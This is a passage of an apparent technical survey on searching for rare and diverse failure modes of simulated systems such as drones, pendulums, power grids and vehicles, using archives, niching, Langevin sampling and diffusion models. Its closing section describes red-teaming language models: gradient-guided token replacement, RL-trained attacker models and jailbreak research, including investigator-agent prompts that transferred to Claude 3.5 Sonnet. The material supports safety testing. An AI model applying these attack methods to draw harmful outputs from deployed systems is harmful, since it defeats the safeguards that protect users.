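Suppose two searches climb the common peak of the two-peak example from opposite sides, with $J$ equal to the severity and $h = 1$. They stop at 1.12 and 2.88, where the repulsion balances the slope. The severity there is 0.85, so the repulsion has kept both searches from reaching a failure. If $J$ is instead ten times the severity, they stop at 1.58 and 2.42. Both inputs fail, but they belong to the same failure. Neither search gets near −2.5, where the rare basin begins, in either case. Repulsion spreads searches out locally, but it carries one into another basin only if the bandwidth is large or there are enough searches to fill the space between the basins.

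Distance also becomes less useful for distinguishing failures as the number of inputs grows. Two independent draws of 1,280 standard normal inputs, the number in Dawson and Fan's drone problem, are about 50.6 units apart on average, with a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose only one input decides how the system fails, and it is 5 in one kind of failure and −5 in the other. If the remaining inputs are random, two failures of the same kind are about 50.6 units apart and two of different kinds about 51.6. That difference is no larger than the ordinary variation, so a bulge, a forbidden neighbourhood or a repelling force based on distance can't reliably separate the two kinds.

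### Archives that keep one failure per type

*Quality-diversity search* avoids this problem by comparing what the system does instead of its inputs. The tester chooses a few features of the behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. For the pendulum, the features might be the direction of the fall and the second in which it happens, which gives ten cells for a five-second simulation. Each cell of this *archive* holds the most severe input found so far that produces that behaviour. The basic procedure repeats four steps:

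1. Pick an input from a cell at random.
2. Change it slightly, either at random or with a gradient step.
3. Simulate the new input and work out which cell it belongs to.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it is more severe than the input already there.

An input competes only with others in the same cell, so the archive keeps a mild failure of an unusual kind no matter how many severe failures of the common kind the search finds.

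The archive can also help a search cross a low-severity valley between peaks. In the two-peak example, an input at −2.5 has a severity of only 0.25, and a gradient search would climb away from it. If the feature is the input itself and cells are one unit wide, the archive keeps this input as long as nothing better has turned up in its cell, and small changes to it lead to −3 and then to −4.

The weakness is the choice of features. If the tester records only the time of the fall, left and right falls at the same time share a cell, and the archive discards the milder one. The search may find both by chance, but nothing directs it toward the one it lacks. Adding features reduces this risk but multiplies the number of cells. Six features with ten values each give a million cells, and filling even a small part of them can take more simulations than the tester can run.

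### Alternating convergence and dispersal

Wolfson (2026), in *CHISAO*, combines several of these ideas in an optimiser for graphics processors, which can run hundreds of searches at once. It alternates between letting the searches climb and driving them apart again, normally for three cycles. Each cycle has six phases:

1. All searches climb for a fixed number of steps.
2. Those that have reached a peak stop moving for the rest of the cycle, provided the peak is within 2.3 units of the highest one found.
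3. The optimiser deletes duplicates among the stopped searches and keeps the higher of each pair.
4. New searches replace the deleted ones, usually along random lines from searches that are still moving.
5. The moving searches climb a smoothed surface, using the average slope at ten randomly shifted points, which hides small bumps.
6. They then go downhill for five steps with momentum, to carry them across a valley before the next climb.

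The last cycle ends after the third phase, so that the results are peaks.

In the two-peak example, a search at 0 goes left in the sixth phase. With Wolfson's momentum of 0.9, it covers 2.19 times the step length $\eta$ in five steps, so it reaches the rare basin if $\eta$ is above about 1.14. A search that starts to the right of the common peak also goes downhill, but away from the rare failure.

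Wolfson tested the optimiser on 42 standard functions and reports "mode recovery", the share of trials that found the highest peak. The name suggests the share of peaks found, but a score of 100 per cent doesn't mean that the optimiser found every failure, or even two. The abstract claims 100 per cent on all 42 functions, but the paper's tables show that the optimiser failed on several. It scored zero on one function with a narrow curved ridge, which three standard optimisers solved every time.

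Wolfson tested which phases matter by turning them off one at a time on seven functions with eight inputs. With random starts, the full method solved five functions in every trial and plain multistart solved three. With starts on lines from the corners, edges and faces of the allowed range, both solved the same six. Better starts therefore helped at least as much as the cycle did. The dispersal phase was essential for one function with random starts, but made another harder. With 32 or more inputs, the full method still solved six functions from the structured starts, while plain multistart fell to five. Wolfson offers no guarantee that dispersal improves coverage.

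Under the rule in the second phase, a peak more than 2.3 units below the highest never counts, even if it is well above the failure threshold, so the optimiser can discard milder failures it has already found. A tester would have to change this rule. Stopping at any peak above the threshold would avoid the problem.

### Niching importance sampling, step by step

Kinnear and DiazDelaO's method steers the search away from known failures without using distances or gradients. Its first stage searches for one failing input in each failure region using *niching*, a term from evolutionary computing for keeping candidates near several peaks at once. The second stage estimates the probability of failure from these inputs.

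The first stage depends on a midpoint test like the one for grouping endpoints. Two inputs $x$ and $y$ belong to the same niche if

$$S\!\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) \ge \min\big(S(x),\,S(y)\big)$$

This test compares severities, so unlike the earlier one it also works for safe inputs. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a start from the input distribution.
2. Take a random walk of ten points from there, choose the most severe, and start a new walk from it that may not visit anything less severe. Repeat this until a walk reaches a failure, progress stops or the number of walks reaches 100.
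3. Keep the last failing input as a *representative* of its niche. If the search found no failure, keep its most severe input instead, so that later searches avoid that dead end too.
4. Draw another start, but reject it if the midpoint test puts it in the same niche as any representative. Reject points on the random walks in the same way.
5. After each rejected start, add slightly more noise to the next draw. The standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.04, and returns to 0 once a start is accepted.
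6. Stop when all 101 noise levels in a row have failed to produce an acceptable start, or when the search has found more than ten failing inputs.

The inputs that pass the test against every representative form the region still open to search. Suppose that in the two-peak example the only representative is the common peak at 2. The open region then runs from −5.2 to −3.14, which contains the whole rare failure but not the whole rare basin. For example, a start at −3 has a severity of 0.5, while the midpoint between it and 2 has a severity of 0.58, so the test detects no valley and rejects the start. The test rejects about 87 per cent of the ordinary draws that fall in the rare basin, and it accepts only about 1 in 1,200 of all ordinary draws.

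The growing noise makes up for this. At the highest level, 12 per cent of draws are acceptable, and the chance that at least one of the 101 attempts succeeds is about 99.9 per cent. Each attempt takes two simulations, one for the start and one for the midpoint, so the whole sequence takes at most 202. Ordinary multistart needed about 5,800 simulations for a 95 per cent chance of finding the rare failure. Much of the gain comes from drawing starts more widely, since 14 starts with a tripled standard deviation also gave a 95 per cent chance. The midpoint test also keeps the method from using simulations to climb the common peak again.

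In the second stage, the method takes longer random walks from each failing input and fits a mixture of distributions to them, with one component per walk. It then draws new inputs from the mixture and corrects for the difference between the mixture and the input distribution. Two walks in the same region produce overlapping components, so the method doesn't count a failure's probability twice if it finds that failure twice, though the repeated search wastes simulations.

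In an example run on the piecewise-linear function, the first stage found exactly one input in each of the two failure regions. In a run on the meatball function, it found seven inputs in four failure regions. A tester who wants a list of failure modes and doesn't need the probability could stop after this stage.

### Results from 100 runs per function

Kinnear and DiazDelaO compared the method with sequential importance sampling and with improved cross entropy, which also moves gradually towards higher severity, but by repeatedly fitting a distribution to its samples. They ran each method 100 times on each function. In the table below, each cell gives the average estimate divided by the true probability, so 1 is correct, followed in brackets by the standard deviation of the 100 estimates divided by their average.

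| System | Inputs | Sequential importance sampling | Improved cross entropy | Niching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-linear function | 2 | 1.31 (2.80) | 0.92 (0.35) | 0.96 (0.07) |
| | 300 | 0.89 (2.73) | 0.01 (1.09) | 0.97 (0.11) |
| Meatball function | 2 | 0.72 (5.22) | 0.98 (0.14) | 0.97 (0.08) |
| | 300 | 1.01 (3.50) | 0.31 (9.93) | 0.98 (0.09) |
| Two masses on springs | 2 | 0.87 (2.62) | 0.75 (0.42) | 0.96 (0.08) |
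| | 300 | 0.96 (3.54) | 0.28 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.11) |
| Vehicle suspension | 3 | 0 | 1.00 (0.25) | 1.08 (0.04) |
| | 300 | 0.01 (6.52) | Nearly 0 (9.91) | 1.01 (0.12) |
| Portfolio losses | 32 | 0.97 (0.21) | 0.99 (0.09) | 0.95 (0.09) |
| | 252 | 0.95 (1.45) | 0.96 (0.09) | 0.92 (0.08) |

Sequential importance sampling often gives accurate estimates when averaged over many runs, but a tester makes only one. On the meatball function with 300 inputs, the average estimate is almost exactly right, but the spread is 3.5 times as large as the average. Most of the estimates were therefore far too low, and a few very high ones offset them.

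Improved cross entropy can be wrong in a way that is harder to notice, because repeating the analysis gives much the same wrong answer. In a version of the piecewise-linear function with 100 inputs, its average estimate was 0.00000027, with a spread of only 0.24. That is close to 0.00000029, the probability of the rarer of the two failures, so the runs had evidently measured that failure quite well and missed the more common one. The two masses on springs also have two failure regions, one about three times as probable as the other. With 300 inputs, the average of 0.28 and the small spread suggest that most runs found only the less probable one.

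The niching method's averages were all between 0.89 and 1.08, with a spread of at most 0.12. With two or three inputs, it used 1,400 to 2,600 simulations, while the other two methods used 10,000 to 39,000. This advantage disappears with many inputs. On the meatball function with 300 inputs, it used about 52,500 simulations, compared with 14,700 for sequential importance sampling and 43,400 for improved cross entropy.

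The tests with 300 inputs don't show how well the method finds several failures when hundreds of inputs matter separately. For the first four systems, Kinnear and DiazDelaO took the small version and replaced each input with a scaled sum of many inputs. Severity still depends on only two or three such sums, and noise added to every input changes each sum by as much as it would change a single input, so the growing noise works as well as it did in two or three dimensions. Only the portfolio problem really depends on hundreds of inputs, and it has just one important failure region.

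The portfolio problem also shows a weakness of the midpoint test. Its failure region has a complicated shape, and the test often classified it as several regions. The second stage usually corrected this because the fitted components overlapped, but the extra searches were wasted.

A more serious limit is the cap of about ten failing inputs. Kinnear and DiazDelaO say that if a system has more important failure regions than the cap allows, the method is almost certain to underestimate the probability of failure. They suggest counting the separate regions that the final mixture covers and, if the count is close to the cap, raising the cap and running the method again. They count a region as important only if it contributes noticeably to the total probability. A tester looking for rare but severe failures should therefore keep every failing input from the first stage, including those that the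 second stage gives almost no weight.

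## Sampling failures instead of climbing to a peak

Most of the methods so far look for individual peaks, and steering away from known failures requires a rule for how far to move. Another approach is to draw inputs at random from a distribution that favours probable and severe ones, instead of searching for the worst input. If the sampling were perfect, how often each failure appeared would depend only on the distribution, not on where the search started.

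### Which distribution to draw from

The most direct choice is the failure distribution, which is the input distribution restricted to inputs that fail. But its density is zero at every safe input, so a search that starts from one has no slope to follow. Dawson and Fan use a smooth density instead:

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{S(y)}$$

where $p_0$ is the input distribution and $S$ the severity. The logarithm of this density is severity plus log-probability, which is also what a search for plausible failures climbs. The climber and the sampler therefore favour the same inputs, but the sampler should also return the less favoured ones, in proportion to their density.

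RADIUM, the later version of the method, includes the failure threshold $S^*$. Dawson and colleagues give its density as

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{-[S^*-S(y)]_+}$$

Here $[x]_+$ equals $x$ when $x$ is positive and $e^x-1$ otherwise. An input 5 points below the threshold gets 0.7 per cent of the weight of an equally probable input at the threshold. Above the threshold, the weight soon levels off, and no failure gets more than 2.7 times the weight of an equally probable one that only just fails.

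The difference is large for the drones, where RADIUM's threshold is 10. Suppose two failures are equally probable and score 20 and 100. The 2023 density is about $5 \times 10^{34}$ times higher for the second, so a sampler would practically never return the first. RADIUM's density is almost the same for both, so how often each one appears depends on the input distribution.

In the two-peak example, severity never exceeds 1, so the 2023 density hardly differs from the input distribution. About 10 per cent of draws from it fail, compared with 7.6 per cent in random testing. Multiplying severity by 10 raises the failure rate to 45 per cent. In both cases, only 0.08 per cent of the failing draws are the rare failure, because the two failures are equally severe and giving severity more weight doesn't change their proportions.

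### One step of the Langevin algorithm

Nobody can draw directly from such a density when there are hundreds of inputs. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* gets around this by moving a single input about at random, under rules that make it spend time in each region in proportion to the density. Dawson and Fan use a version that follows gradients, the *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm*, or MALA. Each step has three parts:

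1. Move the input $y$ a short way up the gradient of the log-density.
2. Add normal noise with variance $2\tau$ to every number in the input, which gives the proposal

$$y' = y + \tau\,\nabla \log p(y) + \text{noise}$$

3. Accept the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y')\,g(y \mid y')}{p(y)\,g(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

and otherwise stay at $y$. Here $g(y' \mid y)$ is the density with which the first two parts propose $y'$ from $y$.

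The first part alone is gradient ascent. The noise lets the chain go downhill, and the acceptance rule corrects the errors that finite steps introduce. The tester doesn't need to know the constant that makes $p$ add up to one, because it cancels in the ratio.

In the two-peak example with severity multiplied by 10, a chain starts at 0 with $\tau = 1$. The slope of the log-density there is 1.67, so the gradient part moves the input to 1.67, where a climbing search would settle. If the noise is −0.17, the proposal is 1.5, and the chain always accepts it. If the noise is 1.33, the proposal is 3, where the density is about a seventeenth of its value at 0. The acceptance probability is 4.6 per cent, so the chain usually stays at 0 for another step.

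### How long a chain takes to cross a valley

The noise can in principle carry a chain from any failure to any other, but to leave a peak the chain has to move against the gradient for many steps. The waiting time grows exponentially with the depth of the valley in the log-density.

Even the shallow valley in the two-peak example slows the chain severely. With severity multiplied by 10 and short steps of $\tau = 0.01$, a chain that starts at the common failure takes roughly 740,000 steps on average to reach the rare one, while random testing takes about 17,000 simulations. Longer steps help in one dimension, because a single jump can clear the valley, but even independent sampling from this density would take about 2,900 draws on average. With many inputs, long steps no longer work, because almost every long random move leads somewhere much less probable and the acceptance rule rejects it.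 The step length in Dawson and Fan's convergence theorem is roughly inversely proportional to the number of inputs.

If a tester runs ten chains for a few hundred steps each, every chain will therefore usually end in the region where it began. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that chains may be slow to move between well-separated peaks and that this biases the sample. Their two remedies are to run several chains from different starts and to use *tempering*.

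### Tempering, sequential Monte Carlo and subset simulation

Tempering begins with an easy distribution and changes it gradually into the one the tester wants. The density at stage $\lambda$ is

$$p_\lambda(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{\lambda S(y)}$$

with $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1. At 0 this is the input distribution, which usually has a single peak. The valleys appear only as $\lambda$ increases, so chains can spread out before there is anything to cross.

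Spreading out helps most when the failures are about equally probable. If a pendulum is as likely to fall to the left as to the right, a tempered population splits roughly in half, and ten chains all end on the same side only 0.2 per cent of the time. The two-peak example shows what happens when the failures are unequal:

| Stage $\lambda$ | Valley between the peaks | Share of the density on the rare side |
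|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.62% |
| 0.5 | About to form | 0.19% |
| 1 | Present | 0.10% |

Slow tempering makes this rare failure harder to find, because the chains move towards the common failure while they can still move freely. If ten chains have mixed well by the time the valley forms, there is only a 2 per cent chance that any of them is on the rare side, compared with 6 per cent for ten ordinary starts from the input distribution.

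RADIUM sets the tempering parameter to $\lambda = 1 - e^{-5i/N}$ in round $i$ of $N$, so in a 50-round run $\lambda$ passes 0.5 in the seventh round. Dawson and Fan included tempering in the earlier method but found that none of their problems needed it for convergence.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* adds selection. It keeps a population of inputs and repeats four steps:

1. Raise $\lambda$ slightly.
2. Give each input the weight $e^{\Delta\lambda\,S(y)}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the increase.
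3. Draw a new population from the old one with probabilities proportional to the weights, so that severe inputs get copied and mild ones disappear.
4. Move every input a few steps with a method such as MALA, so that the copies separate.

Copying can change how a population is divided between two peaks without any input crossing the valley. But once no member is left near a peak, copying can't put one there. Dawson and Fan describe their algorithm as in the style of sequential Monte Carlo, although it omits the third step, so every chain continues. This is less efficient, but a lone chain in a rare basin isn't lost by chance.

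*Subset simulation*, which structural engineers use to estimate small failure probabilities, raises a severity threshold instead of $\lambda$. The tester draws 1,000 inputs, keeps the 100 most severe, and runs short chains from them, rejecting any input less severe than the mildest of the 100. The chains produce 1,000 new inputs, and the tester selects again. Since each round keeps a tenth, six rounds, or about 6,000 simulations, reach a failure with a probability of one in a million.

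A rare mode can disappear in the first of these selections. In the two-peak example, the most severe 10 per cent of inputs have a severity above about 0.88. Among the first 1,000 draws, the average number that reach that level on the rare side is only 0.08, so there is a 93 per cent chance that none of the survivors is there. Later rounds explore around the survivors, so the tester gets a good estimate of the failure probability but finds only one of the two failures.

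### Dawson and Fan's experiments

Dawson and Fan tested sampling on five tasks, three of them in both a small and a large version. They alternated between searching for failures and searching for a better design, so the predicted failures had to be updated as the system changed.

| Task | Numbers in the input | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Robots searching an area for other robots | 100 or 200 | A hider escapes detection |
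| Drones flying in formation | 1,280 | The group loses its connection |
| Power grid | 20 or 80 | Voltage or power leaves its limits |
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 5 | The jet hits the ground |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 7 | The object tips over or does not move |

The experiments compared two samplers with two baselines. One sampler was MALA, and the other dropped the gradient and relied on noise and the acceptance rule. The first baseline was plain gradient ascent on severity plus log-probability. The second did not search for failures and instead improved the design's average performance on random inputs. All methods had the same population size of 5 or 10 candidate failures and the same total number of simulations.

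Each method ended with a repaired design and a few predicted failures. Dawson and Fan then ran each design on 100,000 inputs drawn from the input distribution and checked whether the predicted failures were as severe as the worst outcomes. On the formation and the power grid, the second baseline, like gradient ascent, falsely indicated that the repair had dealt with every predicted failure. On the robot search, the gradient baseline found useful failures. Only the samplers, including the one without gradients, predicted worst-case performance accurately on every problem. The improvement therefore came from sampling, and gradients mainly made the sampling faster.

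The repaired designs also improved, though not on every measure. For the formation, they were much better than either baseline's. For the power grid, they cost more in good conditions but had much lighter tails. For the robot search, they were slightly better than the gradient baseline's but no better than those from the method that used random inputs.

This is good evidence that sampling describes the tail of likely failures better than climbing does, but much weaker evidence about rare modes. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100,000 random inputs, and if every method had missed an even rarer failure, the comparison probably wouldn't have shown it. The comparison also measured severity, not the number of separate failure modes found.

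The experiments also didn't test whether the predicted failures depend on the starts. For the formation, each chain ran for 50 rounds of five steps with $\tau = 0.001$, and the last five rounds were plain gradient ascent, which Dawson and Fan call "quenching". Over the 225 noisy steps, noise alone moves each input by a standard deviation of 0.67, which is small if separate failures lie several units apart. The chains in the robot search could move much farther, since by the same calculation noise alone would move a robot's planned positions by about 3.9 metres, in an arena of 3.2 by 2 metres. Quenching makes the final failures more severe, and in their experience it doesn't reduce diversity. But each chain then ends at the peak of the basin it is in, so basins determine the last stage of the search, as they do in ordinary multistart.

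### What RADIUM adds

Dawson and colleagues extended the tests to 12 environments, including cars, a drone and a robot arm that act on camera images. They computed gradients through the image rendering as well as the physics, and measured how often each repaired system failed on 1,000 inputs from the input distribution. On the tasks without cameras, the gradient-based sampler produced safer systems than either gradient baseline. With cameras, the baseline that climbed to adversarial failures lost its advantage over a gradient-free search, possibly because objects that hide one another make the gradients unreliable. RADIUM was less affected, and its gradient-based version did best on some tasks, since the acceptance rule can reject a long step caused by a bad gradient.

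They also repaired the driving policy of a one-tenth-scale race car in simulation and tried it on the real car. The failure rate fell from 4.4 to 0.6 per cent in 1,000 simulations, and from 25 to 5 per cent (five failures to one) in 20 trials on the car. If the repair had done nothing, a difference at least that favourable in the car trials would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

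Both figures measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, so a repair that removes the common failures but leaves a rare one would score almost as well as one that removes them all. Noise also keeps the search out of narrow optima. Dawson and colleagues consider this an advantage, because such optima may exist only through quirks of the simulator, but the sampler is just as likely to miss a real failure that occurs under a narrow set of conditions.

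### What the convergence guarantees cover

Dawson and Fan prove that MALA comes within a small error $\epsilon$ of the target density after at most about $d^2\ln(1/\epsilon)$ steps, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A chain that has converged no longer depends on its starting point, but the bound does not guarantee that the chains in the drone experiment converged. They ran for 250 steps, while $d^2$ is about 1.6 million. The bound also leaves out a constant that depends on the shape of the surface.

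Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, derived the bound behind this theorem. Theirs contains the factor

$$e^{40LR^2}$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the log-density can change, and $R$ is the radius of the region that may contain several peaks. Outside that region the log-density must curve steadily downwards. When $LR^2 = 1$, the factor is about $2 \times 10^{17}$. This is an upper bound, so real chains may be far faster, but it can't reassure a tester that a few hundred steps are enough.

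The number of steps stays polynomial in the number of inputs $d$ only if $LR^2$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $d$. If the region with several peaks extends as far as typical standard normal draws, $R^2$ grows like $d$ and the bound becomes exponential in $d$.

The theorem also requires the curvature of the log-probability, $m$, to exceed the largest curvature of the severity. If the inputs are normal, the log-probability curves downwards by at least $m$ everywhere, and the severity can never curve upwards enough to cancel it. Their sum then has a single peak, which gradient ascent would find from any start. For normal inputs, the guarantee therefore applies only where the starting point didn't matter anyway. Other input distributions, such as one that is flat in the middle, can satisfy the condition and still allow several peaks, but then the exponential factor returns.

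Ma and colleagues show that sampling can be faster than optimization, partly because a sampler can miss small regions, which may include rare failures that a tester wants to find. They construct a surface whose best point lies in one of exponentially many small balls. Any method that examines the surface one point at a time needs a number of steps exponential in $d$ to find it. A sampler can be much faster on such surfaces because it doesn't have to find that ball, which contains so little probability that leaving it out hardly changes the distribution. If the tester sharpens the density until most draws come from the best ball, Ma and colleagues show that sampling takes exponentially long too.

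Later theory has only partly closed the gap. *Provable Benefit of Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo for Non-log-concave Sampling* (2024) gives bounds for a tempered sampler that don't require a single-peaked target. According to *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information* (2026), such results still need special structure, such as a mixture of simple peaks or a favourable tempering path. *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions* (2025) cites a lower bound for the general problem that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Sampling from multi-modal distributions with polynomial query complexity in fixed dimension* (2025) avoids exponential growth in everything except the number of inputs, so it helps with three inputs but not with 1,280.

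Another response is to accept a weaker guarantee. The 2026 work on Fisher information judges a sampler by how well the slopes of its log-density match those of the target. The plain Langevin algorithm meets this standard in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. But matching slopes does little to ensure the right balance between separated peaks. If a sampler has the right shape around each of two failures but gives one of them a hundredth of its proper weight, its slopes differ from the target's only in the valley between them, where there are almost no samples, so it can meet the standard and still under-report that failure.

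### Learning to generate failures

A chain has trouble with valleys because it moves in small steps. A generative model, which turns random noise into whole inputs, can produce one failure and then a completely different one. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, trained a *diffusion model* to do this. Such a model learns to remove noise from examples a little at a time, and then makes new examples by starting from pure noise. Their method, DiFS, works without gradients of the simulator:

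1. Draw inputs from the input distribution, simulate them, and record how far each was from failing.
2. Train the model to generate inputs for a requested distance from failure.
3. Request distances between the current threshold and zero, and simulate the results.
4. Tighten the threshold so that the closest 30 or 50 per cent of the new results pass it.
5. Retrain on every input so far that passes, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

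This method resembles subset simulation but uses a learned model instead of Markov chains. Earlier examples also stay in the model's training data, so a region is not lost just because one batch misses it.

Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with two other methods, using the same number of simulations for each. The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly fits a distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the inputs closest to failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) introduced the other method, which uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure. To measure *coverage*, they collected 1,000 true failures by random testing and counted how many had a generated failure nearby.

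| System | Method | Coverage | Share of draws that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 inputs | DiFS | 0.88 | 67% |
| | Cross entropy | No failures | 0% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.03 | 91% |
| F-16, 1,200 inputs | DiFS | 0.98 | 69% |
| | Cross entropy | 0.34 | 42% |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 0.002 | 41% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing made the system fail more often than DiFS did, but covered only 3 per cent of the true failures. It looks for the single most likely failure, so low coverage is expected. The lander can drift off the pad to either side, and DiFS found both kinds of failure. On a two-input toy problem with two equally probable failure regions, DiFS had a coverage of 0.84 and the other two methods were both below 0.5. On the F-16, the coverage of the cross-entropy method varied so much between the five repeats that its standard deviation was as large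 as its average.

A search can have high coverage without finding many failure modes. Delecki and colleagues found separate modes only for the lander and an inverted pendulum, so the F-16 coverage figure describes variety within what appears to be one mode. The true failures used as a reference also came from random testing, which took two billion simulations for the lander. A mode that makes up 0.08 per cent of all failures contributes on average fewer than one of the 1,000 reference failures, so missing it would change coverage by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

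*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* later applied the method to driving. It also measures *density*, which is higher when generated failures match the prevalent ones. Its baseline is a cross-entropy method with a single bell curve, which can't represent two separate failures well, so outperforming it is little evidence that the method finds rare modes.

For the commercial truck, Warner and colleagues had only 1,000 simulations for training, compared with up to 100,000 in the original tests. Their trained model caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Braking could not have prevented four of the collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. Each collision cost 52 cents of computing, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing. More varied failures may well be worth the extra cost, but nine collisions are too few to show which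 failure modes exist. A failure mode that accounts for a tenth of all collisions would be missing from a sample of nine independent collisions 39 per cent of the time.

### What perfect sampling leaves out

Suppose a sampler had none of these problems and returned independent draws from the failure distribution. In the two-peak example, the rare failure would still make up only 0.08 per cent of these draws on average. The chance that 1,000 perfect draws all miss it is

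$$(1-0.00077)^{1000} \approx 0.46$$

Sampling takes about 3,900 failing draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the rare failure at least once. Plain gradient ascent needed only 481 runs, because a run can find the failure by starting anywhere in its basin. This accidental advantage is lost when the influence of the starting point is removed.

More computation or a better algorithm won't change the 0.08 per cent, because it is the correct figure for the target distribution the tester chose. To see rare failures more often, the tester has to change that distribution.

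### Flattening, equal effort and reweighting

The simplest change is to flatten the input distribution before restricting it to failures. For normal inputs this means increasing the standard deviation. With perfect sampling, the two-peak example then gives:

| Inputs before restriction to failures | Rare share of the failures | Failing draws for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | 0.08% | About 3,900 |
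| Standard deviation doubled | 7% | 42 |
| Standard deviation tripled | 15% | 19 |
| Uniform from −5 to 5 | 25% | 11 |

The tester can still recover the correct probabilities by *reweighting* each draw in proportion to $p(y)/q(y)$, where $p$ is the density that the tester cares about and $q$ is the one that produced the draw. With the standard deviation doubled, 1,000 failing draws give the tester about 70 rare failures to study. Each of these counts for about a hundredth as much as a common one, so together they again make up 0.08 per cent of the estimated failure probability.

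Reweighting becomes unreliable when the tester flattens many inputs. Each irrelevant input whose standard deviation is doubled makes the weights more uneven and divides the effective number of draws by 1.5. With ten such inputs, 1,000 draws carry about as much information as 16. With a hundred, a single draw usually dominates the estimate. This is another reason to flatten only the inputs that matter.

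Another option is to give each failure mode or scenario the same effort. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* trained a separate diffusion model for each direction that cars came from, so that collisions with cars from the north no longer dominated the samples. To get the overall failure probability, the tester multiplies the failure rate in each scenario by how often the scenario occurs and adds up the products.

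This works well for divisions that the tester can name in advance. It doesn't help find an unknown mode within a division, such as a rare kind of collision with cars from the north. Niching importance sampling partly solves this problem by searching for a separate failing input in each region before it estimates anything.

### When to sample in proportion

Proportional sampling is the right choice when the tester wants to know how often the system will fail, or what a typical failure looks like. In the two-peak example, leaving out the rare failure lowers the estimated failure probability by 0.08 per cent of its value. An estimate from 1,000 random simulations has a standard error of about 11 per cent, so the omission makes no practical difference. Proportional sampling is also the right choice for an engineer who has time to repair only a few equally severe faults and wants to reduce the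 failure rate as much as possible.

Drawing failures in proportion to their probability alone is the wrong choice when the rare failure does much more harm. If the rare failure in the example did 1,000 times as much harm as the common one, it would account for 44 per cent of the expected harm. The tester should then draw failures in proportion to probability times harm, and six perfect draws would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rare one. This requires a severity measure that reflects the actual harm, and an input distribution that is accurate far from ordinary conditions, where there is usually the least data to check it.

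## Searching for failures of language models

A language model reads a text and continues it one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *red teaming*, developers and outside evaluators look for *prompts*, or input texts, that lead a model to give harmful or false responses. They often train a second language model, the *attacker*, to do this. These searches also keep finding the same few failures that are easy to reach. But searching over text differs in what a gradient can do, where a search starts and what counts as a likely input.

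### What a gradient can do with words

There is nothing halfway between one word and another, so a search over text can't follow the gradient in small steps, as a search over images can by making a pixel slightly brighter. The gradient can still help choose which words to replace. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses it as a linear estimate of how much the model's score for an output would change if one token replaced another. The paper's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so a 30-token input has about 1.4 million possible single replacements. One gradient computation is enough to rank them all, but confirming that a replacement helps requires running the model.

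The estimate is poor when words matter in combination. If a failure occurs only when two particular words appear together, adding just one of them doesn't help, so the surface is flat around an input that contains neither. Wu and Hilton compared a method that scores each token separately with one that moves through whole inputs. The first did better on their smaller models and the second on their larger ones. They attributed this to larger models being less linear.

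### Which prompts are likely

For the drones, the input distribution described the wind, but there is no agreed distribution for prompts. Wu and Hilton drew tokens independently from eight artificial distributions, one of which produces strings of unrelated English words. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the queries.

Many searches use the probability that an ordinary language model gives to the prompt. This discourages gibberish, but it is a poor guide to what people will type. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists three grammatical prompts that all scored as highly effective. The prompts' log-probabilities were −26, −83 and −88, which makes the first more than $10^{24}$ times as likely as either of the others, partly because it is shorter.

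A language model's failure probability always depends on a distribution that the tester chose, and another tester could reasonably choose a different one.

### Seed prompts and untrained attackers

A search that edits text starts from a *seed prompt*. Seeds often come from people, even in the archive methods that keep one failure per type. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that one such method needed prompts written by human testers to fill its archive at the beginning. Different seeds also don't guarantee different failures. *Jailbreak Attack Initializations as Extractors of Compliance Directions* (LeVi, Himelstein and colleagues, 2025) found, mainly on Llama-2, that gradient searches of a given type converge from different starts on much the same direction in the model's internal activations.

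When the tester trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, the start is whatever the attacker writes before training. The usual objective rewards effective prompts and subtracts a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for writing differently from the original model. The attacker that maximises this objective writes prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original attacker and $R$ the reward. This has the same form as the density that Dawson and Fan sample from, with the untrained attacker in place of the input distribution. If two prompts earn the same reward and the untrained attacker wrote one of them 100 times as often, the ideal trained attacker does too, whatever the value of $\beta$.

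*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the starting point can matter. Li and colleagues trained attacker models, called investigators, against the small open model Llama-3.1 8B. One investigator had first learned from real conversations with chatbots, which may include attacks written by people, and another had first learned from synthetic conversations. Both succeeded against Llama on all 50 harmful requests. But when Li and colleagues tried the resulting prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those from the investigator that started with real conversations worked for 26 per cent of the requests, and those from the other worked for none.

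### How a trained attacker collapses

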